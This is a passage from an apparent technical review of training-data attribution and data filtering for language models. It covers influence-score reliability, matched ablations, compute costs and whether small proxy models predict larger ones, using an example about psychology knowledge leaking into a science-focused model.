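Using the wrong formula for the optimiser also lowered the correlations, to only 0.37 to 0.48 for GPT-2 with the formula for the simplest kind of training. Hardware rounding and similar effects mattered much less. A developer can correct the formula but cannot shorten pretraining to a hundred steps, and the early part of a long run is particularly difficult because so many steps follow it. Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of the size of each example's error that doesn't require retraining. It had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors, so a developer could use it to discard the least reliable scores.

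Even an accurate score may apply only to the run that produced it. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in windows that differed in batch size, optimiser or damping. The rank correlations between the lists ranged from −0.01 to 0.09, and lists from different seeds agreed no better. This is a serious limitation for developers, who want to use scores from one model to choose the data for another. However, a pattern in the kinds of text at the extremes of the ranking did carry over between runs.

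### High scores at both ends of the ranking

The arithmetic came in four formats, which Lee and colleagues call families. Worked examples solve a problem step by step in the format of the test. Primitive facts are single calculations, such as 88 × 2 = 176. Verbal procedures describe the steps in words, and code traces present them as a program. Worked examples and primitive facts were consistently over-represented among the most helpful 5% of blocks, but almost equally over-represented among the most harmful 5%.

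Ruis and colleagues saw the same pattern with computer code. A family can dominate both ends of a ranking without being useful overall. Suppose 100 of a family's 1,000 blocks each lower the loss by 10 units, 100 each raise it by 10, and the rest do nothing. The family's scores add up to zero. If another family's 1,000 blocks each lowered the loss by 1 unit, none would appear among the extremes, but together they would lower the loss by 1,000 units.

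The researchers measured net benefit separately by deleting text and retraining. They removed an eighth of the new text, either from one family or at random, and trained on the rest for eight passes, starting from the checkpoint where the larger model first solved some test problems. The table compares the results, averaged over three seeds, with each family's share of the extreme scores at that stage. A share of 1 matches chance.

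| Text removed | Share of most helpful 5%, relative to chance | Share of most harmful 5%, relative to chance | Test problems solved after removal (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 1.21 | 1.23 | 144 |
| Web text | 0.16 | 0.19 | 163 |
| Random blocks | – | – | 148 |

Among the four arithmetic families, those with a larger share of the most helpful blocks also showed a larger loss after they were deleted. This is encouraging, although four families would fall into the right order by chance one time in 24. But the shares of the most harmful blocks give the same order, so extreme scores seem to show which text the model is sensitive to, not whether that text helps or harms. Worked examples also share the test's format, so a model trained without them may have failed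 partly because it had not learned how to write the answer.

The families' average scores were close to zero and changed sign from one stage of training to another. A developer would use these averages to estimate the effects of removing data, but the pattern that carried over between runs was in a different quantity.

### Finding the sentences that taught a rule or a fact

Sometimes researchers know which text taught a model something, and can check whether attribution finds it. Sindlinger and colleagues did this with matched ablation, training GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens with and without the sentences that contained a grammatical pattern or stated certain facts. For each test item that the model trained with those sentences got right and the model trained without them got wrong, they scored a sample of about 5 million training sentences and counted how many of the ten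 highest-scoring ones came from the removed text.

| What the model learned | Sentences from the filtered text among the top ten, best method |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in certain questions, and words like "anymore" that need a negative | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, in a model trained on openly licensed text | 35% |
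| Facts, in a model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

Keyword search found the right sentences for "himself" 100% of the time, probably because those sentences contain the same words as the test item. It matched the best attribution method on the questions but did worse on the other two patterns and on facts.

A low percentage does not always mean that attribution failed. For "The boy hurt himself", high-scoring sentences included "The boy hurt his knee" and others like it, which may well have helped the model learn the rule. On the Wikipedia model, only 19% of the top ten sentences found by one of the better methods mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. Most mentioned only one half, which can still affect the answer by making a name more familiar. But 22% were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which the researchers say scored highly because a step in the scoring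 favours very short texts.

Filtering lowered the models' factual accuracy surprisingly little, from 18.8% to 15.1% for the model trained on openly licensed text and from 20.5% to 17.3% for the Wikipedia model. The drops were small partly because gains on some facts offset losses on others. Only the full model was correct on 8% to 9% of the facts, and only the filtered model was correct on about 5%.

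Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing one city's name can make another easier to choose. Random variation could also explain some of the changes, because each condition had one seed and the paired models read their data in different orders. Some of the facts may therefore have been lost by chance, in which case no attribution method could have found the sentences responsible. Filtering had a much clearer effect on some of the grammar, such as words like "anymore", where accuracy fell from 86% to 54%.

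Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided this uncertainty by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on documents about made-up functions and rules, which it could not have learned from any other text. They varied how many documents stated each fact. With one document per fact, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 per fact, fewer than 10% of the right documents were among its top 50. The corresponding figures for EK-FAC were 70% and 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that used the same wording as the test questions reduced TRAK's accuracy to almost zero.

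These conditions are close to what a developer would face in a search for psychology leakage. Many documents repeat the same information about people, and many others merely look like the test questions. Yu and colleagues found that part of the problem is the loss function. If the model gives the correct token a probability *p*, then

$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}} = (1 - p)\, \nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

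where $L_{\text{log-odds}} = -\log \frac{p}{1-p}$. Once a model has learned a fact well, *p* is close to 1 and the usual gradient almost vanishes at the very token that states the fact. With *p* at 0.99, it is a hundredth of the alternative. Averaging over the whole document then hides what little signal is left, as it might hide a surgeon's one remark about a frightened patient.

The remedy is to use the log-odds loss and average only the ten or so highest-scoring tokens in each document. Across six attribution methods, this increased the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. Yu and colleagues also tested the changes by retraining, using a standard benchmark of real facts. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest lowered the retrained model's accuracy by 8% with the usual loss and by 40% with the log-odds loss. For EK-FAC, making both changes increased the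 drop from 30% to 46%. However, a score based on ten tokens no longer estimates the effect of removing the whole document, so a developer could not add up such scores to estimate the effect of removing a field.

### Deleting the highest-scoring data

General tendencies may have less definite sources than facts do. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to score each training example for its influence on toxic completions. To try to make the model less toxic, they deleted the highest-scoring examples and retrained it from scratch. Deleting up to 10% of the data cut toxicity by 10% or less. Deleting half cut it by 33%, but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

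Coalson and colleagues had more success when they instead penalised the model during training for predicting certain tokens. To select these tokens, about 2% of the total, they subtracted each token's influence on harmless completions from its influence on toxic ones. The penalty made models up to ten times less toxic than ordinary training did. But it teaches a model to avoid the selected tokens, so its success does not show that leaving them out would have worked. The researchers chose a penalty because they thought a model could still learn toxicity from whatever remained after deletion. Their results fit O'Brien and colleagues' suspicion that filtering works better on specific knowledge than on propensities.

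In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in fine-tuning. They studied how four models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to decline questions that have no reliable answer. For each model, they selected the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples with the highest influence on this behaviour and the 2.5% with the lowest. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and unstable effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Keeping the questions but rewriting the answers had strong effects in the intended direction, much stronger than rewriting random examples.

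The same happened with refusals of harmful requests. On one safety benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.841 after normal fine-tuning. Deleting the examples predicted to help most lowered the score to 0.825, but deleting random examples lowered it further, to 0.806. Rewriting the examples predicted to help most so that they encouraged the opposite behaviour lowered it to 0.416, while rewriting random examples in the same way lowered it to 0.631.

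The examples with high influence scores were apparently relevant to the behaviour, but leaving them out made little difference. A developer who plans to exclude data needs to know the effect of excluding it. Fine-tuning is an imperfect guide to that effect, because the pretrained models may already have been able to decline questions. Deletion can also work when the source of a behaviour is concentrated. Kowal and colleagues reduced evil behaviour by removing high-scoring examples, but they had deliberately made half of each dataset bad. Psychology is probably less concentrated in a scientific corpus.

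### The defenders' reply

The main reply is that attribution should suggest experiments, not replace them. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that its real value is in explanation. A ranking of documents applies to one model, but a property that the top documents share might also matter for new models and corpora. A developer could test that property and then filter data by it without running attribution again. Matlin is familiar with the failures, having led the study of social reasoning in OLMo 3 and been the senior author of *MathaMAGICal*.

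The essay reports no new experiments and concedes most of the criticisms. It accepts that summed document scores do not equal a group's effect and that broad categories can hide opposing influences. It treats the toxicity experiment as a good example of responding to failure. When deletion failed, Coalson and colleagues found that common words and stray tokens were distorting the scores, corrected for them and got a better result. But Matlin and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that the improved method finds a property that transfers to another corpus, or that it outperforms a classifier that needs little compute.

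People often confuse five questions about attribution, each of which needs its own evidence. The table applies these questions to the claim "neuroscience papers cause psychology leakage".

| Question | Evidence needed for neuroscience papers | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | High attribution scores on a stated test of predicting people, for a stated change to the data | Whether the papers would matter in a later training run |
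| What might explain it? | A close reading of the high-scoring papers that compares several explanations, such as findings about behaviour or wording that resembles the test | Whether the model really depends on the feature that the readers noticed |
| Does the pattern predict new cases? | Correct predictions about papers, tests or models that played no part in finding the pattern | Whether changing the training data would have the predicted effect |
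| Does changing the data change the ability? | A comparison that isolates the papers' effect on predicting people and on other abilities | Whether the explanation was right, and whether the result holds for other corpora |
| How do the data shape the model's computation? | A separately tested account of how the papers affect the model's internal features, and how those features affect its predictions | Which data the developer should use |

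The claim about neuroscience mainly concerns the fourth question, because leakage is defined as a difference between models trained with and without the papers. High attribution scores are evidence on only the first question, and even a very convincing explanation of them would not make up for the missing comparison. Matlin and colleagues regard unlearning as a way to screen candidates, and call for testing them by retraining or continued pretraining.

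A developer does not have to answer the five questions in order. One who only wants to know whether to drop neuroscience can go straight to matched ablation, without knowing why the papers matter. Knowing why becomes useful if the developer wants to keep most of the field. If the leakage came mainly from descriptions of patients' choices, a filter could remove those passages and leave the papers about cells. The developer would then need another matched ablation to check the filter.

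Matlin and colleagues also say that their position fails if filters based on attribution do no better on new corpora than simpler ways of choosing data, given the same total budget. For psychology leakage, the simpler methods would include keyword search and a classifier that recognises descriptions of behaviour. Outperforming them is a demanding condition, because keyword search has already beaten attribution at finding some of the responsible sentences.

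When a prediction fails, the explanation may be wrong or the scores may be inaccurate, and Matlin and colleagues recommend retraining small models to tell which. The developer with six life-science fields could do this with the 64 models from the factorial design. The developer would add up each field's scores, use the totals to predict the result for each of the 64 combinations, and compare the predictions with the actual results. This gives an LDS for whole fields instead of random subsets. If the LDS is high and the predicted effects are about the right size, the developer has some reason to use the scores for finer choices, such as which neuroscience journals to test next. If the LDS is low, a high total for neuroscience is no reason to remove the field.

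## What the experiments cost and whether small models can stand in for large ones

A developer can afford the 64 models of a factorial experiment only if each one is fairly small. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, so the total is

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens, roughly the size of OLMo 3 7B and its training mix, takes 2.5 × 10²³ operations. An H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in a well-run training job. One run therefore takes about 175,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), or about a week on a cluster of 1,000 chips.

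The most advanced models need far more computation. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 2,000 times as many. The table shows how many GPU-hours three designs would need at each size. The leave-one-out design has 16 runs per arm.

| Design | Runs | 7-billion-parameter model | Model the size of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
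| One field, one run with it and one without | 2 | 350,000 | 690 million |
| Six fields, factorial | 64 | 11 million | 22 billion |
| Six fields, leave-one-out | 112 | 20 million | 39 billion |

At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the factorial experiment would cost $22 million with the smaller model and $44 billion with the larger one.

No company has enough computing power to spare for 64 training runs the size of Grok 4's. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives the world's total AI computing capacity in January 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the total at the end of 2025. On those figures, the 64 runs would occupy all of OpenAI's chips for 14 to 20 months. Runs the size of a current frontier model's would probably need even more computation, because the amount used to train frontier language models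 has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth has continued since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest runs now need around 5 × 10²⁷ operations.

### The cost of attribution

Attribution looks cheap by comparison. The whole study of social reasoning in OLMo 3 used about 37,000 GPU-hours, a fifth of the cost of training one such model. The first version of the paper, *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, breaks this down (the items add up to slightly less because the researchers rounded the total up):

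| Work | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Sorting the corpus by topic and format | 8,000 |
| Computing gradients for the sampled documents | 20,000 |
| Computing query gradients and estimating curvature | 212 |
| Calibration and trial runs | 1,500 |
| Unlearning | 6,000 |
| Testing the models | 500 |

Only the gradients, the curvature estimates and the trial runs are costs of attribution itself. A matched ablation would also require sorting the corpus.

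The study used little compute mainly because it scored only 10.5 billion tokens from a 6-trillion-token mix. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 10.5 billion tokens would take only about 300 GPU-hours, so computing the gradients took about 65 times as long per token as training does. At that rate, scoring all 1.26 billion distinct documents would take 4.5 million GPU-hours, equivalent to 25 training runs. Better software could greatly reduce this, but not below the compute needed for about one training run.

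The computation needed for attribution can grow more slowly than that for training, because the sample of documents doesn't have to grow with the corpus. Suppose a new model has 100 times the parameters and 10 times the training tokens. Training it takes 1,000 times the computation, but scoring the same number of sampled documents takes only 100 times as much. Matlin and colleagues also saved the documents' gradients, so each new benchmark needed only a few GPU-hours for its own gradients, and CPUs could do the comparisons.

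The saved gradients have to be heavily compressed. At two bytes per number, the full gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes, so storing one for every document in the corpus would require about 18 billion gigabytes. Liu and colleagues' software can instead store the signals entering and leaving each layer, from which the gradient can be computed exactly, but this saves space only for short texts. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the signals take up less space than the full gradient when the text has fewer than 2,000 tokens. The average document in the OLMo 3 sample had about 1,850, so this method would save very little space. Matlin and colleagues instead compressed each gradient to about 8 kilobytes, which took 44 gigabytes for the sample and would take about 10,000 for the corpus. Keeping as much detail as Chang and colleagues did would take about 300,000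 gigabytes for the corpus.

Attribution also requires the training corpus, which many companies do not publish. Matlin and colleagues name OLMo, Pythia and the models trained on the Common Pile as families that are open enough. Outsiders can run a matched ablation on any corpus they have, but the results will apply to that corpus, which may differ greatly from a frontier company's.

### Ways to run fewer or shorter experiments

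A developer can save computation by sharing most of the training between runs. The developer trains a single model for 90% of the run, saves it, and starts 64 branches from that checkpoint, each with a different combination of fields in the last 10%. This takes as much computation as 7.3 full runs instead of 64. But the branches share the quirks of one checkpoint, so they probably vary less than independent models would. If so, error bars based only on the branches would be too small.

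The larger problem is that a model may learn the relevant facts before the branches begin. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) grouped training examples by when a reference model had learned them, then resumed training from checkpoints at 25%, 50% and 75% of a run, each time showing the model more of one group. The most useful examples were the ones the model was about to learn, so they came from later groups at later checkpoints. Some other examples had become no more informative than noise. If a model learns early that frightened people put things off, removing psychiatry papers from the last 10% of training will wrongly suggest that the model learned nothing from them.

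The developer can avoid this by leaving all six fields out of the first 90% of training and adding them back in the branches. The experiment then measures how much each field teaches a model that has never seen it. This assumes that concentrating the documents near the end of training works like spreading them over the whole run. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin and colleagues suggest a related test, which Blakeney and colleagues described in 2024. Developers often give a model extra specialised data at the end of training, and they can leave one dataset out of that final phase to see what it contributes. The test is most informative for a developer who already plans to add the data at that stage.

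Proxy models save much more compute. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters. The largest needed up to 7 × 10²⁰ operations each, or about 490 GPU-hours at the speed assumed above. A factorial experiment with 64 models of that size would take about 31,000 GPU-hours, less than the OLMo 3 attribution study.

That figure is probably too low. Magnusson and colleagues report using about 820,000 GPU-hours in total. Even if all 1,050 of their models had been the largest size, the calculation would give only 510,000. Small models often use large chips inefficiently, and the total may include failed runs. A developer should allow for several times the calculated number of GPU-hours.

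| Design for six fields | GPU-hours | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 64 full runs, 7 billion parameters | 11 million | The results hold for models larger than 7 billion parameters |
| 64 branches over the last 10%, 7 billion parameters | 1.3 million | Also that data seen late has the same effect as data seen throughout |
| 64 full runs, 1 billion parameters | At least 31,000 | The results hold for models larger than 1 billion parameters |

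Attribution can also reduce the number of ablations. Comparing sixty subfields by leaving out one at a time, with 16 runs per arm, would take 976 runs, or about 470,000 GPU-hours with 1-billion-parameter models. If attribution can narrow the list to five subfields, the developer needs only 96 runs and saves over 400,000 GPU-hours, far more than the attribution uses.

This works only if the important subfields are on the short list, and attribution tends to miss fields that can substitute for one another. To check, the developer could train one more arm of 16 models with neutral text in place of all 55 rejected subfields. If those models are clearly worse at predicting people, something important is missing from the short list.

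### Choosing between datasets with small models

Several groups have tested whether the training data that works best for small models also works best for larger ones. Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 corpora, including versions of one corpus without its code or without its Reddit posts. For each pair of corpora, they checked whether the one that produced the better 150-million-parameter model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model, judged by average accuracy on ten benchmarks. It did in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Training the small models took about 2% as much computation as training the large ones.

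Six fields make 15 pairs, so a ranking with 80% accuracy would have three of them wrong. A developer comparing fields might do worse, because two separate corpora often differ more than two versions of the same corpus that are each missing a different field. For some corpora, the standard deviation between seeds of the 1-billion-parameter models reached 2 percentage points on most benchmarks. For the same precision, that would require four times as many runs as a standard deviation of 1 point.

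*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) compared losses instead of accuracy. The study trained models of several sizes on each of ten datasets and tested them on six kinds of text. The losses of models with 57 million parameters generally correlated strongly with those of models with 760 million, although the small models used 1/175 of the computation. The correlations were weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which test factual question answering, particularly for the smallest models, with 40 million parameters. The ten datasets differed greatly, which makes strong correlations easier to obtain.

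Training settings can matter as much as model size. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared 23 training datasets, six of which were copies of one corpus with a single domain removed. They tuned the larger models separately for each dataset, as a company would before an important run. When models with 70 to 125 million parameters were trained at the usual learning rates, their rankings of the datasets correlated below 0.75 with those of a model several times larger. With much lower learning rates, the correlation rose above 0.92.

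Their explanation starts with the effect of a single training step on the test loss, where *η* is the learning rate and *H* is the Hessian of the test loss:

$$\Delta L_{\text{test}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{test}}^{\top} \nabla L_{\text{train}} + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, \nabla L_{\text{train}}^{\top} H\, \nabla L_{\text{train}}$$

The first term measures how well the training data's gradient matches the test gradient, and the second measures how much curvature reduces the improvement. Suppose, for illustration, that dataset A lowers the loss by 3*η* − 2*η*² and dataset B lowers it by 2*η* − 0.5*η*². At a learning rate of 0.1, A lowers the loss more (0.28 versus 0.195). At a learning rate of 1, B does (1.5 versus 1). Real learning rates are far smaller. At a very low rate, the second term is negligible, so the ranking depends on how well the gradients match. Wang and colleagues find that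 this match is fairly stable across model sizes.

Training at a very low learning rate may work less well for measuring psychology leakage than for measuring general data quality. A model trained this way learns little, so it will probably stay near chance on any test of beliefs or choices, and the developer will have to use loss instead. The ranking will then mostly reflect how closely each field's text resembles the test text. A field that helps indirectly, by teaching the model concepts it needs to learn from other documents, could rank too low.

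There is less evidence on whether attribution scores transfer. Khaddaj and colleagues used TRAK scores from small image classifiers to predict how a large one would respond to different training sets. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the linear datamodeling score (LDS) was 0.21 with scores from the large model itself and 0.19 with scores from a model a thousandth of its size. The small model's scores predicted the large model's behavior almost as well as its own scores did, but neither set was very accurate.

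For language models, they instead tested data selection, using proxies of various sizes to choose training data for a 760-million-parameter model. Every proxy's choices beat random data, but the benefit began to shrink when the proxy used about a quarter of the large model's computation. Coalson and colleagues' work on toxicity offers some support at a slightly larger scale. They used a 160-million-parameter model to choose which tokens to penalise, and Matlin and colleagues note that the same choices worked for models with up to 1 billion parameters. All the models learned from the same text, so this does not show that a choice made on one corpus would work on another.

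### Filtering at larger sizes

Even if small models rank fields correctly, the effect of removing a field could shrink or grow with model size. Rathi and Radford (2026) targeted medical knowledge in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They removed medical content from a corpus of educational web pages and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. One method removed whole documents, and another removed only the medical tokens.

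They measured the effect as a slowdown, which is the computation used to train the filtered model divided by the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30 when they removed documents and over 7,000 when they removed tokens. If training data grows in proportion to model size, computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 then means that the filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 1/84 of its parameters, or roughly 21 million. The document-filtered model does about as well as an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters.

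Both slowdowns grew with model size. Suppose the loss falls in proportion to $C^{-a}$ on unfiltered data and $C^{-b}$ on filtered data, where *C* is the amount of computation, measured in units of the amount at which the two losses are equal. If *b* is smaller than *a*, then

$$\text{slowdown} = C^{\,1 - b/a}$$

If *b* is half of *a*, the slowdown is 10 when *C* is 100 and 100 when *C* is 10,000. A small proxy would therefore underestimate the slowdown that filtering causes in a large model.

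This is the best evidence so far against the sceptics' argument that larger models can work out what filtering has removed. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as models grew, whereas it should have closed if the sceptics were right. On two medical exams, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. But medicine has many technical terms and specific facts, and a model of that size is not very good at inference, so we can't conclude from this result that filtering would work on a model that can prove major theorems.

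The difference between the two methods also suggests that removing a whole field's papers would leave some of its subject matter in the data. The models apparently learned a good deal from medical remarks in otherwise unrelated documents, and filtering by document missed many of these remarks. Deleting all psychiatry papers would likewise leave remarks about frightened patients in surgical reports.

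In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied filters for quality rather than subject matter. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on samples of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, and on filtered versions of the same samples. With little computation, models trained on the filtered versions did better. But with the smallest sample, models with at least 330 million parameters did better when trained for long enough on the unfiltered text than when trained on any of the five filtered versions.

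Adding documents whose words had been shuffled into random order made a 15-million-parameter model worse at predicting normal text, but in most cases it eventually made a 330-million-parameter model better. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" near each other, and the larger model could apparently use that.

Results from small models can therefore be wrong about whether a dataset helps or harms a larger model, as well as about how much. This matters for psychology leakage because the relevant information may be faint or badly organised, such as a column of dropout dates in a trial report. A small model might learn nothing from such data, or become slightly worse, while a much larger one learns when people give up on treatment. Mohri and colleagues did not test this, and their larger models had the advantage of training on a small sample many times.

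Rathi and Radford's results are consistent with this. Removing medical text left their models with little to learn medicine from, whereas Mohri and colleagues gave larger models more text, which the models learned to use. Together, the experiments suggest that as models grow, careful removal may become more effective, but models may also learn more from whatever text the filter misses.

If the trend in Mohri and colleagues' experiments continues, training on the full 240-trillion-token web collection would become better than training on a standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ operations, 2,000 times as many as Grok 4 used. Below that scale, quality filters should still help. But if a company is short of text, removing entire scientific fields may hurt its models more than a small experiment would suggest.

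A developer can check whether an effect changes with size without spending much more. If the number of tokens rises in proportion to the number of parameters, a model half the size takes a quarter of the computation. Repeating an experiment at a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of the largest size adds

$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{16} + \frac{1}{64} + \dots = \frac{1}{3}$$

of the original cost. The developer can then see whether the removal effect of psychiatry data grows, shrinks or changes sign. But Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of extrapolating from several sizes, and none was better at picking the best corpus than spending the same amount of computation on models of a single size. The trend is more useful as a warning that a ranking might reverse than as a precise forecast.

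### Why psychology may transfer less well

A small model may lack the ability the developer wants to study. Rathi and Radford could use their medical exams only with their largest models, because even the smaller models trained on unfiltered data scored too low. The problem is probably worse for reasoning about beliefs, since some 1-billion-parameter models do no better than chance on false-belief stories.

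Magnusson and colleagues found that SocialIQA was difficult to predict at every size they tried. Small models' accuracy on it gave little indication of which corpus would be better for a 1-billion-parameter model, and predictions improved steadily only after compute passed a threshold. Below that threshold, a developer who compared corpora by SocialIQA accuracy could run hundreds of ablations and learn almost nothing about which corpus to use.

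A small model's loss can sometimes help predict a large model's results when its accuracy does not. In Khaddaj and colleagues' experiments, small models did no better than chance on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a description of an everyday scene, but their losses correlated strongly with the large model's. Magnusson and colleagues made two coding benchmarks predictable by measuring the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. The same change did not help them predict the large models' accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks.

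The useful signals in a small model's loss probably come from simpler skills that larger models also use. A small model can learn some of which feelings usually go with which events, and that knowledge may be enough to answer questions about what a friend would feel. On false-belief stories, a small model's loss may mostly reflect how familiar it is with the things the stories mention, such as keys and halls.

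Larger models may also learn about people differently from small ones. A small model might need a paper to state that recovered patients are impatient. A larger one might infer it by combining the meaning of *K* in one paper with a table of values in another. If so, removing psychiatry papers would affect the larger model less than the small one, and removing tables would affect it more. Experiments on the two models could then give different answers about which field matters more.

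Pretraining is also only one part of building a modern AI system. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes how companies hire hundreds of experts per skill to write example answers, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. These materials record how people think and what they approve of. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on practice tasks, can also teach it about people if human ratings determine the reward. For example, a STEM AI trained to write explanations that engineers rate highly is learning to predict engineers' judgments.

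Synthetic data, meaning training text written by other models, could bring back what a developer removed. Suppose the developer deletes all psychiatry papers, then uses a general-purpose model to write a million biology problems with worked solutions. That model was trained on the psychiatry papers, as well as novels and social media. Some of its problems may describe patients who skip their medication for realistic reasons. If the developer filtered only the original corpus, those problems would remain in the training data.

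Small pretraining experiments usually leave out these later stages, but the developer can add them to a matched ablation by giving both models the same post-training and measuring the gap between their scores before and after. If removing psychiatry data lowers the score by 8 points before post-training and by 2 points afterwards, the later data probably made up for most of the loss, unless both models are close to a perfect score.

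Post-training also complicates attribution. Matlin and colleagues calculated the documents' gradients with the pretrained version of OLMo 3 but the benchmark gradients with the post-trained version, which followed the question format more reliably. Comparing the two sets of gradients requires an assumption about how post-training changed the curvature of the loss, and they used the simplest one. That assumption is much less likely to hold for a frontier model that has had far more post-training.

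### The largest tests so far

No frontier developer appears to have published a matched ablation or a corpus-wide attribution study of one of its leading models in 2025 or 2026. Chen and colleagues ran their filtering experiment at such a developer, but they trained new models for it. Wang and colleagues report that data teams at frontier companies routinely use small proxies to choose pretraining data, so these companies may have relevant unpublished results.

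O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the largest of known size discussed here to have a scientific subject removed from their pretraining data. Each full run took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, and training Grok 4 took roughly 22,000 times as many. The introspection experiment used a model with 32 billion parameters but removed data only from a stage after pretraining.

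Researchers have checked attribution against retraining only at much smaller sizes. The largest model here that was retrained from scratch after data was deleted is Coalson and colleagues' 160-million-parameter model, trained on a billion tokens. In their tests on models with up to 1 billion parameters, they penalised tokens instead of deleting them. Luo, Wang and colleagues deleted high-scoring examples and repeated only the fine-tuning, which takes far less computation, on models with up to 7 billion parameters. Their results were weak and unstable.

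Grosse et al. and Liu et al. ran attribution on much larger models, with 52 billion and 110 billion parameters respectively. Neither group retrained a model of that size without the high-scoring data, so nobody knows how well the scores would have predicted the effect of removing that data.
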